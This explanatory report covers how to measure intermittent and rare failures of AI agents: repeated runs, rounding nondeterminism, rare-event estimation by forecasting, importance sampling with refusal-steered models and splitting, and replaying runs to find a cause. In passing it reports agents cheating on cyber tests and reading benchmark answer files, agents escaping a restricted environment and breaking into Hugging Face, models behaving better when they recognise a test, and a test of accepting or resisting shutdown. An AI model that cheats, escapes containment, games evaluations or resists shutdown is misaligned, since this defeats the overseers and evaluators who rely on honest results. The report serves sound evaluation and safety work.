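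Performance on short tasks was a poor predictor of performance on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B had similar success rates on the shortest tasks (74.7 and 75.8 per cent), but on the longest tasks Llama succeeded 54.5 per cent of the time and Qwen3 only 34.3 per cent. Khanal and colleagues define reliability as pass^3, which requires all three attempts at a task to succeed, but their published curves plot the average success rate. The curves show that agents fail more often on long tasks, but not whether results vary more between repeated attempts at the same long task.

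Another of their measures, the "variance amplification factor", divides the variance of results on long tasks by the variance on short ones. It exceeds 2.3 for the four strongest models, which Khanal and colleagues interpret as a sign of capability. But a pass/fail result with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), so the average success rates almost determine the factor, and it adds little information to them. For example, Qwen3 32B succeeds on 72.7 per cent of shorter tasks and 48.8 per cent of longer ones. Those rates alone give variances of 0.198 and 0.250, and the ratio of the second to the first is 1.26, the same as the reported factor.

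Khanal and colleagues also argue that success falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict, but eight of the ten models do better than predicted on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. The prediction treats a task four times as long as four short tasks in a row, so a model's expected success rate is its short-task rate raised to the fourth power. For Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, this gives 30 per cent, but the model succeeds on 63 per cent of the longer tasks. Qwen3 30B does worse than predicted, with 22 per cent against 33. Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed faster decline to errors that come in clusters, but for a given error rate per step, clustering leaves more runs with no errors at all.

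The number of steps in a task may matter more than how long the task takes a person. Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit for completed parts of a task, and the average credit in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, whereas software tasks that take as long need 15 to 25.

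### Sampling and rounding

Random sampling of tokens is the obvious source of variation, and a tester can isolate its effect by running the same agent on the same tasks at temperature zero. When Bjarnason and colleagues did this, the spread between passes did not shrink in any configuration, and it grew in some. Runs still diverged at temperature zero, but later. For DeepSWE-preview on one scaffold, the median first difference moved from the fifth token to the 56th. DeepSWE-preview also solved fewer tasks at temperature zero, 20.4 per cent compared with 31.4 per cent at its recommended temperature, while Devstral 2 did equally well at both.

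Something other than sampling must therefore make runs diverge. In one example, Qwen3-32B tried twice at temperature zero to add a feature to Django, a web-programming library. The first 93 tokens of reasoning were the same in both runs. At the 94th, one run planned to search for a particular part of the code, and the other planned to check the source code more generally. Neither run had used a tool yet, so different tool results cannot explain the split. The first run then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

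The likely cause is rounding. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how rounding varies between identical requests. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer loses the 0.1 when it rounds the first sum. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model calculates its token scores with an enormous number of additions, and a server handles several users' requests in a batch. To keep the server's processors busy, the software divides the additions differently for small and large batches. The last digits of the scores therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digits can change which comes first, and the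 rest of the run follows from the new token.

Identical prompts can produce different outputs because the order in which the software adds numbers can change with the size of the batch being processed. When Thinking Machines computed one row of a matrix multiplication alone and then as part of a larger batch, the results for that row differed. A common explanation is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave the same result every time. Changing the software so that it always adds in the same order removes the variation. According to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's developer forum, 1,000 copies of one prompt produced 80 different completions with standard server software and one with the modified version, which ran more slowly.

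*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and version of the graphics processors, as well as batch size, change a model's responses. The effect is greatest in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, so an early difference has more text in which to grow.

The wholesaler doesn't control server load and probably can't see it. It may differ between two nights with identical orders and instructions, and the agent may write a false report on only one of them. Rounding may just add randomness that changes the outcome of individual runs but not the overall failure rate, so busy servers don't necessarily cause more false reports.

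Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero to measure variation from causes other than sampling. But the reasoning models had no temperature setting, so they ran with the providers' defaults and may have kept their sampling randomness. A difference in consistency between a reasoning model and an older one may therefore come partly from the settings. Rabanser and colleagues add that zero temperature may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to do their best work.

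### Tools, environment and wording

An agent's environment also varies between runs. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and may word the same request differently each time, so GPT-4o's pass^8 reflects variation in both the agent and the customer. Web research is even harder to repeat because pages and search results can change between attempts. Testers can measure the environment's effect by deliberately changing it and keeping everything else the same.

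Rabanser and colleagues did this by making tools fail with timeouts, server errors and similar faults. They divided each agent's accuracy with faults by its accuracy without them and capped the result at 1. Most agents scored close to 1, which suggests that tool faults hardly matter. The test was gentler than it sounds, however. The software introduced a fault into 20 per cent of calls, but according to the published pseudocode it then retried each of these calls up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 per cent chance of recovery. An error reached the agent only if all three retries failed, which happens on

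0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 2.1 per cent of calls.

An agent with a near-perfect score has therefore coped with occasional errors, but might still fail if a tool stopped working for an hour. A ledger connection that drops halfway through a write also differs from a call that returns an error, because it can leave partial data behind.

In a separate experiment, the researchers changed the format of the data but not its meaning, for example by renaming database fields or writing "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". This again made little difference to most agents, with scores in the tracker between 0.82 and 1.

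Changes in wording had a larger effect. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite each task in five ways that imitate real users, with typing errors, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. One version of a question about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower was "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". Across the 15 agents, accuracy after rewording was between 0.76 and 0.96 times the original accuracy. For several models, accuracy fell more on the open-ended GAIA tasks than on τ-bench. In τ-bench only a few sequences of tool calls are valid, so an agent that misreads a request has fewer ways to go wrong.

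These ratios can hide variation on individual tasks. Suppose rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail. Its accuracy is unchanged, so it gets a perfect score for robustness. A tester who wants to know whether wording triggers a particular failure should run that task many times with each wording and compare the failure rates. The wholesaler's instructions are the same every night, so a change in wording could explain the false report only if it occurred somewhere else, such as in the text of the orders.

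### Runs that cheat

Models can misbehave as intermittently as they make errors. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that models cheated on between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent of runs in its cyber tests, which measure skill at hacking. At those rates, a tester who runs a model once will usually see no cheating. Five runs have a 33 to 53 per cent chance of including at least one case, and reaching a 95 per cent chance takes 20 to 37 runs. These calculations assume that the model is equally likely to cheat on every run.

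Asking the agent afterwards does not reliably reveal which runs were bad. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. The values in the tracker are between 0.54 and 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An agent that misjudges its own mistakes may still correctly identify when it has cheated, but a tester would need to check its answer against the transcript.

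Once testers have found the irregular runs, they have to decide how to score them. Suppose an agent succeeds honestly on 60 runs out of 100, fails on 28 and cheats its way to the answer on 12. Its success rate is 60 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 68 per cent if the tester discards those 12 runs, and 72 per cent if they count as successes. A tester who discards them is assuming that, without cheating, the agent would have done as well on those runs as on the others. If the agent cheats mainly when it cannot solve a task, the remaining runs are easier than average and the 68 per cent figure is too high.

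The rule for scoring irregular runs affects some measures far more than others. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule.

Small changes in the success rate can have such large effects because the horizon is the task length at which a falling success rate crosses 50 per cent. If success falls by five percentage points each time task length doubles, the 12 points gained by counting cheating as success in the example above move the crossing by 2.4 doublings, making the horizon more than five times as long. A slower decline would lengthen it further. More repeats would reduce the statistical error around each of METR's three figures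 but would not remove the differences between them, because the scoring rule causes those differences. A reader needs all three results, or the number of irregular runs and the rule used to score them.

Cheating can also make an agent look more consistent, because an agent that looks up the answer every time will appear both accurate and reliable. When the Princeton team checked its own GAIA tests, it found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and that many had gone directly to websites with copies of the benchmark. Some folder names also revealed that the task came from GAIA. The team has since removed the answers and the benchmark's name, and blocked common websites that host copies.

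Runs that stop for technical reasons pose the same scoring problem. In a pilot for *Beyond pass@1*, three models ran on free accounts that reached their daily limits after the short tasks but before the long ones. The missing long tasks inflated the models' apparent success rates by up to 15 per cent. Khanal and colleagues excluded 46 affected runs from the pilot results and switched to paid services for the main study.

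### Why a failure rate does not identify a cause

Comparing a failed run with a successful one shows where they first differ, but the failure need not have begun there. Bjarnason and colleagues found that almost all pairs of runs diverge early, typically within the first 1 per cent of the transcript, even when both succeed. In the Django example, the narrower search at the 94th token may have made failure almost certain, or the agent may have had a good chance of recovering until it chose the wrong place for its change. To find out which, an investigator would need more than the two transcripts. They would have to restart the run from several points and count how often it fails from each, which instrumented runs make possible.

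Repetition also cannot reveal the effect of anything that stays the same in every repeat. Later researchers found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. An agent that handles such a task correctly can fail it on every attempt, and more attempts only make it seem more certain that the agent is at fault. To find ambiguous retail tasks, Yao and colleagues ran each task more than 40 times and examined those with few or no successes. A person still had to read each of those tasks to see whether the fault lay in the agent or the test. Evaluation awareness presents the same difficulty, since every repeat contains the same clues that it is a test.

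A cause that varies between runs can be just as hard to find if nobody records it. If the wholesaler logged the ledger's connection, it could compare the failure rates on nights when the connection dropped and nights when it held. Even a clear difference might have another explanation, such as a nightly backup that both breaks the connection and locks the ledger. To test whether the dropped connection itself causes failures, the wholesaler could switch off the backup for a set of rehearsals and cut the connection in a random half of them.

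## Forecasting and sampling methods for failures too rare to reproduce by repetition

Suppose a software firm supplies the ledger agent to 5,000 wholesalers, and on one run in a million the agent deletes a ledger instead of adding to it. The firm would need about three million test runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one deletion. If it stopped after 10,000 clean runs, it could conclude from the rule of three only that the rate was below three in 10,000, a bound 300 times the true rate. Its customers complete about 1.8 million runs a year, so they can expect about two deletions a year. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) argues more generally that people use language models so much that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent afterwards.

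Researchers have found two main ways to estimate the rate of a rare failure with fewer runs. They can measure how close each test query comes to causing the failure and extrapolate to a larger number of queries, or make the failure happen more often and correct for the increase.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

An ordinary test runs each query once and records a pass or a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour in question. For the ledger agent, a query would be one night's orders, and the firm could estimate this probability by running the agent many times on a copy of them. A night with a one-in-100 chance of a deletion is far more dangerous than one with a one-in-a-billion chance, but both will usually pass a single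 test.

The forecast uses only the riskiest queries. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is roughly the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest is roughly the level that one in 100 reaches. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

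ln(1/n) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Extending the line gives Q(n) for values of n far larger than the test. The same relation can be written as a power law:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(1/a), where C = e^(b/a)

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −ln Q by the same factor, which is two thirds in the invented example below.

| One query in | reaches an elicitation probability of | Source |
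|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

No query in this test had more than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing the failure, but the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to cause it about once in 60 attempts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent values approximately follows a distribution from one of three families. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the chance of exceeding a high score x is approximately e^(−(x − μ)/β), where μ and β are constants, so its logarithm falls in a straight line as x rises. Jones and colleagues expect elicitation scores to belong to this family by analogy with the regular way a model's prediction error falls during training.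 This analogy is a reason to try the method, but experiments are needed to show whether it works.

The forecast levels also give the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries runs once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each query is unlikely to cause one. For example, 10,000 queries that each have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a failure will produce at least one failure 63 per cent of the time.

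### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, and tested two of Anthropic's Claude models along with their base versions. They fitted a line through the top ten scores in small sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is, and this method underestimated in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

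The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent figure, the other 28 per cent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method doesn't yet give a margin of error for each forecast, so a developer cannot tell a good forecast from a very bad one. The line is fitted to only ten points, and another sample of test queries may give a different line. When Jones and colleagues forecast the share of queries above a given risk level, averaging over many test sets cut the typical error from a factor of six to a factor of 2.4, but a developer would have to pay for the extra sets.

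In most of these experiments, the researchers used a shortcut: they calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model, although a real failure can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 full responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a key term. The average error there was only a factor of 1.5. But 500 samples cannot measure an elicitation probability of one in a million, so this result applies to much more common failures.

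Another test covered ordinary use, with 100,000 sets of instructions that a developer might give an assistant for business, medicine and other fields. The model then chose between two actions, such as accepting or resisting a temporary shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of the bad choice were off by about 15 per cent on average. However, a model's answer to a two-option question may not predict what an agent would do when carrying out real work.

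The largest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover six, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes agents to make their failures easier to forecast. The fine-tuning uses a small set of tasks to fit the line and a large set to represent real use.

Forecasting reduces the number of queries to measure, but not the number of runs each one needs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that an event with probability μ occurs about once in 1/μ ordinary runs. Measuring 1,000 queries for failures that occur once in 10,000 runs would take at least ten million runs.

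### Making the failure more likely and correcting for it

*Importance sampling* reduces this cost by running an altered model that fails more often. Let p(x) be the original model's probability of producing the text x, and q(x) the altered model's. The investigator runs the altered model k times and sets h(x) to 1 for each failure and 0 for each good run. The estimate of the original model's failure rate is

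(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the *weight* of a run. If the original model is 500 times less likely than the altered one to produce a particular false report, that report counts as 1/500 of a failure. To calculate the weight, the investigator multiplies each model's probabilities for the successive tokens of the text, then divides the original model's product by the altered model's.

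Suppose that only two messages count as false reports from the ledger agent, and that the investigator runs an altered agent 1,000 times:

| False message | Original probability | Altered probability | Weight | Expected count in 1,000 altered runs | Contribution to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Totals agree" | 0.00008 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 40 | 0.00008 |
| "No differences found" | 0.00002 | 0.05 | 0.0004 | 50 | 0.00002 |
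| Either | 0.0001 | 0.09 | | 90 | 0.0001 |

The estimate is one failure in 10,000 runs, with a standard error of about 13 per cent of that value. Plain repetition would need about 630,000 runs to be as precise.

The saving depends on the altered agent failing in the same ways as the original. Suppose the original agent also writes a third false message, "Ledger verified", with probability 0.0001, and the altered agent writes it with probability 0.00001. The true failure rate is now 0.0002. If the altered agent is run in batches of 1,000, the third message never appears in about 99 of every 100 batches, and the estimate from each of those is about half the true rate. In the remaining batch the message appears with a weight of 10, and the estimate is about 50 times the true rate. The average over many batches is correct, but an investigator usually has only one batch. If the altered agent could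 never write the third message, the average would also be too low.

A judge's mistakes also matter more here. The altered agent completes a good run 91 per cent of the time and the original 99.99 per cent of the time, so a good run has an average weight of about 1.1. If the judge wrongly flags one good run out of 1,000, that error adds about 0.0011 to the estimate, which is 11 times the true rate in the table. An investigator should read the flagged runs with the largest weights before trusting the result.

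### Using steered models to estimate harmful responses

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) created the altered model by steering, which means adding or removing a direction in a model's internal activations during a run. They averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a candidate for the direction that leads the model to refuse. Removing part of that direction makes harmful answers more common.

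Stronger steering produces more failures to count, but it also moves the model further from the original and makes the weights more uneven. Small differences compound over a long text, so if the two models' probabilities differ by 1 per cent in the same direction at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000. To limit this, Angell and colleagues blended the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, and switched to the original model after the first part of the response, so that the two sets of probabilities were identical from then on. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the amount of steering, the blend and the point at which to switch.

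Angell and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, without wording designed to defeat the models' safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of requests when it always took the top-scoring token. With 10,000 random responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. Importance sampling generally needed only 1,000 responses to match the rates found with 10,000. In further tests of flattery and invented facts, they report accurate estimates with 5 per cent of the samples, and say that 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

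At that probability, however, 10,000 ordinary responses contain one harmful answer on average, so they provide only a rough check. The comparison also left out requests for which the ordinary responses contained no harmful answer. Some published estimates are far too low to confirm by repetition, such as five in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4. That estimate may be correct, or it may be too low because the steered model produced only harmful answers that the original would almost never write and missed a more likely one.

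Rewording the same request raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer to 1.5 in 1,000. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways, without changing its meaning or trying to defeat the safeguards, and many of these variants shifted the estimate by several orders of magnitude. Plain sampling also showed that wording matters. In 100 responses per request, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5 per cent of the original requests, but to 31 per cent when each was replaced by its riskiest variant. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when a user asks the same thing differently.

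To estimate the risk from unseen wordings, researchers measured 30 per cent of the variants and predicted the worst case among the rest. If a share F of measured queries has an elicitation probability at or below some level, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that level is 1 − Fⁿ. The predictions were close, but a random split puts variants of the same request in both groups, so the result supports predictions for new wordings more than for new subjects.

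The method requires access to the model's weights, so a firm that rents a commercial model cannot use it. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single responses from models that do not reason at length before answering. They explain how to extend the calculation to conversations, where the user's replies cancel out of each sample's weight if the user would respond to both models in the same way. The results of an agent's tool calls would cancel for the same reason, but the agent's own text would remain in the weight, and a run of 40 steps contains a lot of it.

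### Reaching a rare failure in stages

*Multilevel splitting* divides one rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a probability of one in a million is the product of six probabilities of one in ten. An investigator can start with 1,000 runs, keep the 100 that came closest to failing, generate 900 new runs that come at least as close, and repeat. Six stages take 5,500 runs, compared with three million by simple repetition. The method requires a graded measure of how close each run came to failure.

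*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applies splitting to models whose internals the researchers cannot see. Their program, RareTrap, draws 200 random numbers and uses a small, separate language model to convert them into a 40-token prompt. It sends the prompt to the model under test and measures a property of the response, such as its length. RareTrap keeps the numbers that produced the most extreme tenth of responses and changes them slightly to create new prompts. It accepts a new prompt only if the response still measures above the current threshold.

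With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the longest tenth of responses exceeded 878 tokens. The next two thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, each passed by a tenth of the responses that had passed the one before. Of the responses above 8,118 tokens, 33.5 per cent reached the target of 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

This took 3,700 runs. The same number of plain repetitions would produce about one such response. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3 per cent after 1,900 runs. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the limit, hidden reasoning had used the whole allowance, so the user would have received no text.

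Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with plain sampling in four cases. In each case, the average of five RareTrap estimates fell within the 95 per cent interval from plain sampling, but the researchers do not claim to have confirmed the method for much lower probabilities. The calculation also assumes that a prompt always produces the same response. The researchers ensured this for the open-weight models by always taking the top-scoring token, but GPT-5.4 and Claude sampled at random. With those two models, a prompt could therefore survive a stage because of one unusually long response that it would seldom produce again.

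The probabilities also depend heavily on the small model that helps to write the prompts. The rate of extreme repetition for Qwen3.8-27B was 5 per cent with one such model and 0.09 per cent with another. Neither set of prompts resembles a sample of what users write, and Eshra and colleagues say the results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in real use. A developer can still use one fixed set of prompts to compare models, or versions of one model before and after a repair.

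Splitting can also work on unfinished responses. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically shift their sampling budget towards partial responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event. They sample only from the original model, which avoids the risk that an altered model fails in different ways. Recognising the promising partial responses is difficult. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* explains that the ideal score for a partial response is its chance of leading to the event. Before the first token, that score is the probability the investigator wants to know.

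### Choosing between too high and too low

Researchers who compare these methods need a way to score their errors, and the usual formulas break down when a method returns an estimate of exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is

∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

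The small constant ε prevents an infinite penalty at zero, and α sets the relative penalties for underestimates and overestimates. At α = 1.5, the penalty for an estimate ten times too low is about the same as for one ten times too high. At α = 2, it is nearly five times as large.

The score was applied to transformers of one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice, for tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. About 4.3 billion samples per type of input supplied the true values, although that many samples contain only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event. Importance sampling over input texts often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero.

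Parulekar and Liu's own method applies splitting to the model's internal activations instead of its input text. Its estimates centred most closely on the true values. An older method, which recombines parts of observed activations as if they were independent, tended to give estimates that were too high. When overestimates and underestimates were weighted equally, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the other. The older method did better when underestimates were weighted much more heavily, because its errors were usually overestimates.

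A firm deciding whether to release an agent that might delete ledgers could reasonably prefer the cautious method, but false alarms may do more harm when a firm is choosing which of 50 possible failures to investigate first. The ranking of the methods may not hold for larger systems, because the models tested were tiny and each event was a single token. Splitting on activations can also produce internal states that no real text would cause.

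### Applying the estimates to real use

All these methods estimate a failure rate for a particular set of queries, and when failures are rare, a small gap in that set can make the estimate wrong. Suppose the agent deletes a ledger once in a million runs on the firm's test orders. One real night in 1,000 includes a type of refund that the test orders lack, and on those nights the agent deletes the ledger once in 100 runs. The real failure rate is then about 11 in a million, so even a perfect estimate from the test orders would be about 11 times too low.

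Jones and colleagues tested larger numbers of queries but not different kinds. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that users may find new applications and attackers may adapt to the model. Simulating deployment with real conversations would make the queries more realistic, but Eshra and colleagues note that very rare events are still hard to measure by sampling directly this way.

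Evaluation awareness can bias the estimates even if the test queries match real ones in subject and wording. Importance sampling corrects for the investigator's changes to the model, so it recovers the original model's failure rate on the test prompt. If the original model behaves better because it recognises that prompt as a test, the corrected rate will be lower than the failure rate in real use.

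The ledger supplier would also have to choose a method that fits its access to the model and the failure it is testing for. If it rents a commercial model, it cannot steer the model or calculate the importance weights, so it would have to use splitting. It could score each run by the share of ledger entries the agent removed, and search for orders that lead to increasingly large losses. This would work if the agent sometimes removed a few entries. If the agent always removed none or all, every run before the first deletion would have the same score, and the supplier would have to rely on plain repetition.

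## Instrumented runs: tracing an intermittent failure to its cause

The wholesaler can investigate the false report without waiting another 600 nights for it to recur. If the software recorded enough of the failed run, an investigator can rebuild the agent's situation at any step, restart it from there and look for the point where it went wrong. *Instrumentation* is anything added to a run to record what happens inside it, such as logs, saved states or readings of the model's internal activity.

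### What to record

To replay a run, an investigator needs a record of everything that influenced it.

| Record | What it includes | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | Instructions, tool descriptions, the night's orders, any memory from earlier runs | The replay tests a different task |
| Model version | The dated version, since a general name may point to a newer model later | The replay tests a different model |
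| Sampling | Temperature, random seed, the tokens the model produced | The replay takes another path from the first unlikely token |
| Server | Hardware, software versions, batch size if known | Rounding changes close choices between tokens |
| Tool results | Every result in full, with errors and timings | A timeout or partial result disappears |
| Environment state | Copies of the ledger before the run and after each change | The agent resumes with a ledger that contradicts its transcript |

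The seed is the number from which the software generates its random draws. Reusing it reproduces the run only if the token probabilities are also identical, and rounding on a busy server can alter them. Saving the tokens themselves is therefore safer. A language model computes its internal state from the tokens so far, so feeding the saved tokens back in restores that state at any step, apart from rounding differences.

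A firm that rents a commercial model may not receive all of this text. Some providers supply only a summary of the model's reasoning, and even the summary is sometimes missing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found up to 80 per cent of the reasoning summaries missing when it tested the model on long simulated hacking tasks.

Software versions and settings are easy to overlook. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 705 failures reported by people who ran open-weight models on their own machines. It traced 45.7 per cent to the surrounding software and hardware and another 25.4 per cent to the users' configuration. Most of the failures (61.1 per cent) were crashes, which users easily notice. Silent failures, such as an agent's false report, are less likely to appear in such a sample, so the shares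 may differ for the ledger agent.

A full record takes up a lot of space, since a long run can exceed 100,000 tokens. Moshkovich and Zeltyn (2025), in *Taming Uncertainty via Automation*, suggest recording a sample of runs and switching to fuller records when something looks abnormal. Neither method suits a rare, silent failure. If the wholesaler fully records one night in ten, it has a 90 per cent chance of missing the one bad night, and a false report of success looks normal, so it would not trigger fuller records. It would be better to record every run in full and delete the record only after someone has compared the ledger with the orders.

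### Comparing failed and successful runs

An investigator can compare the failed run with successful ones to find the first difference that matters. The first difference in wording is seldom useful, because even successful runs usually differ from each other almost immediately. Actions and tool results are easier to compare. Huo and colleagues describe a method, Graphectory, that converts each transcript into a graph of actions and their order, which makes it easier to match runs that did the same things in different words.

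Suppose the failed run had 30 steps. At step 14 the ledger connection dropped halfway through a write, and the tool returned a timeout error. At step 15 the agent reported that the entries had gone through. The connection had also dropped on seven of the 199 successful nights, but each time the agent reopened the ledger to see which entries were missing. Step 15 is therefore where the failed run first differed from every successful run in the same situation. Comparing it with just one successful run would probably have missed this, because the connection held on most nights.

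The difference at step 15 is only a candidate cause. If investigators look for 500 unusual features that each occur in 1 per cent of runs, they will find about five in an average run, whether or not it failed.

### Replaying with one component fixed

To test whether a candidate cause matters, the investigator fixes one component at its value from the failed night, takes the others from ordinary nights and replays the job many times. Suppose the agent never fails in 200 replays with the failed night's orders and a steady connection, but fails in 23 of 200 with ordinary orders and a connection that drops during the write. The dropped connection clearly raises the failure rate. The orders alone probably don't matter much, although 200 replays without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 1.5 per cent.

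Varying one component at a time can miss a failure that occurs only when two conditions coincide, such as a dropped connection and an unusually large order on the same night. If each of four components is set to either its value from the failed night or its ordinary value, testing every combination takes 16 sets of replays.

Tool results are hard to hold fixed because a recorded result applies only if the agent issues the same command again. If the replayed agent sends the ledger a query that the original agent never sent, the record has no result for it, and the investigator needs a working copy of the ledger in the right state. Huo and colleagues note that current testing software gives developers little help with replaying failures.

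Replaying a recorded run unchanged can test a monitor. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an example. OpenAI's agents had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with new safeguards, they alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The recorded agents could not react to the safeguards, so the replay shows when the safeguards would have alerted the team but not what the agents would have done next.

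### Restarting from saved points

*Resampling* means restarting a run many times from a saved point to see how often it goes on to fail. The ledger agent fails in about one of every 200 runs started from the beginning, so very few restarts from there are informative. Restarts from later in the failed run may fail often enough to measure. Suppose the investigator restarts the run 200 times from each of five points, using a copy of the ledger whose connection drops as often as the real one's.

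| Restart point | Failures in 200 restarts | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 1 | 0.5% |
| After step 13, before the connection drops | 1 | 0.5% |
| After step 14, when the tool returns a timeout | 24 | 12% |
| After step 15, when the agent writes that the entries went through | 142 | 71% |
| After step 22, when the agent skips the comparison | 198 | 99% |

The largest rise comes at step 15. The 71 per cent figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the difference from 12 per cent is too large to be due to chance.

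The chance of failure before a step is the average of the chances after it, weighted by how likely each continuation is:

P(failure before the step) = Σ P(continuation) × P(failure after that continuation)

The investigator can use this to see how a timeout leads to failure. Suppose that in 30 of the 200 restarts from step 14, the agent again wrote that the entries had gone through, and 21 of those runs failed. Only three of the other 170 failed. The chance of failure is then

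(30/200 × 21/30) + (170/200 × 3/170) = 12 per cent

and the unsupported claim preceded 21 of the 24 failures.

The connection dropped on eight nights out of 200, or 4 per cent. If 12 per cent of those nights end in a false report, dropped connections would cause a failure on 0.48 per cent of all nights, close to the observed rate of one in 200. The failure therefore needs both a dropped connection and an unlucky choice by the agent, although one failure is too few to rule out another cause.

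Restarting 200 times from every step of a 30-step run would take 6,000 partial runs. The investigator can reduce this to about 1,000 by testing the middle step, then the middle of whichever half contains the rise in the failure rate, and so on. This assumes that the failure rate rises once and stays high. But an agent may make a mistake, recover and make another, so it is safer to begin with widely spaced steps and add more around each rise.

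### How far back the error lies

In the invented run, the agent goes wrong at step 15 but the bookkeeper receives the false message at step 30. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gaps among 83 failed banking runs by Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max. The tasks came from τ-bench, which lists the actions each one requires. In 78 of the runs, the agent got at least one required action wrong or left it out, and the paper treats the earliest such error as the root cause. In 62 of those 78, the root cause came before the final failure. The median distance was four required steps, and the longest was 26.

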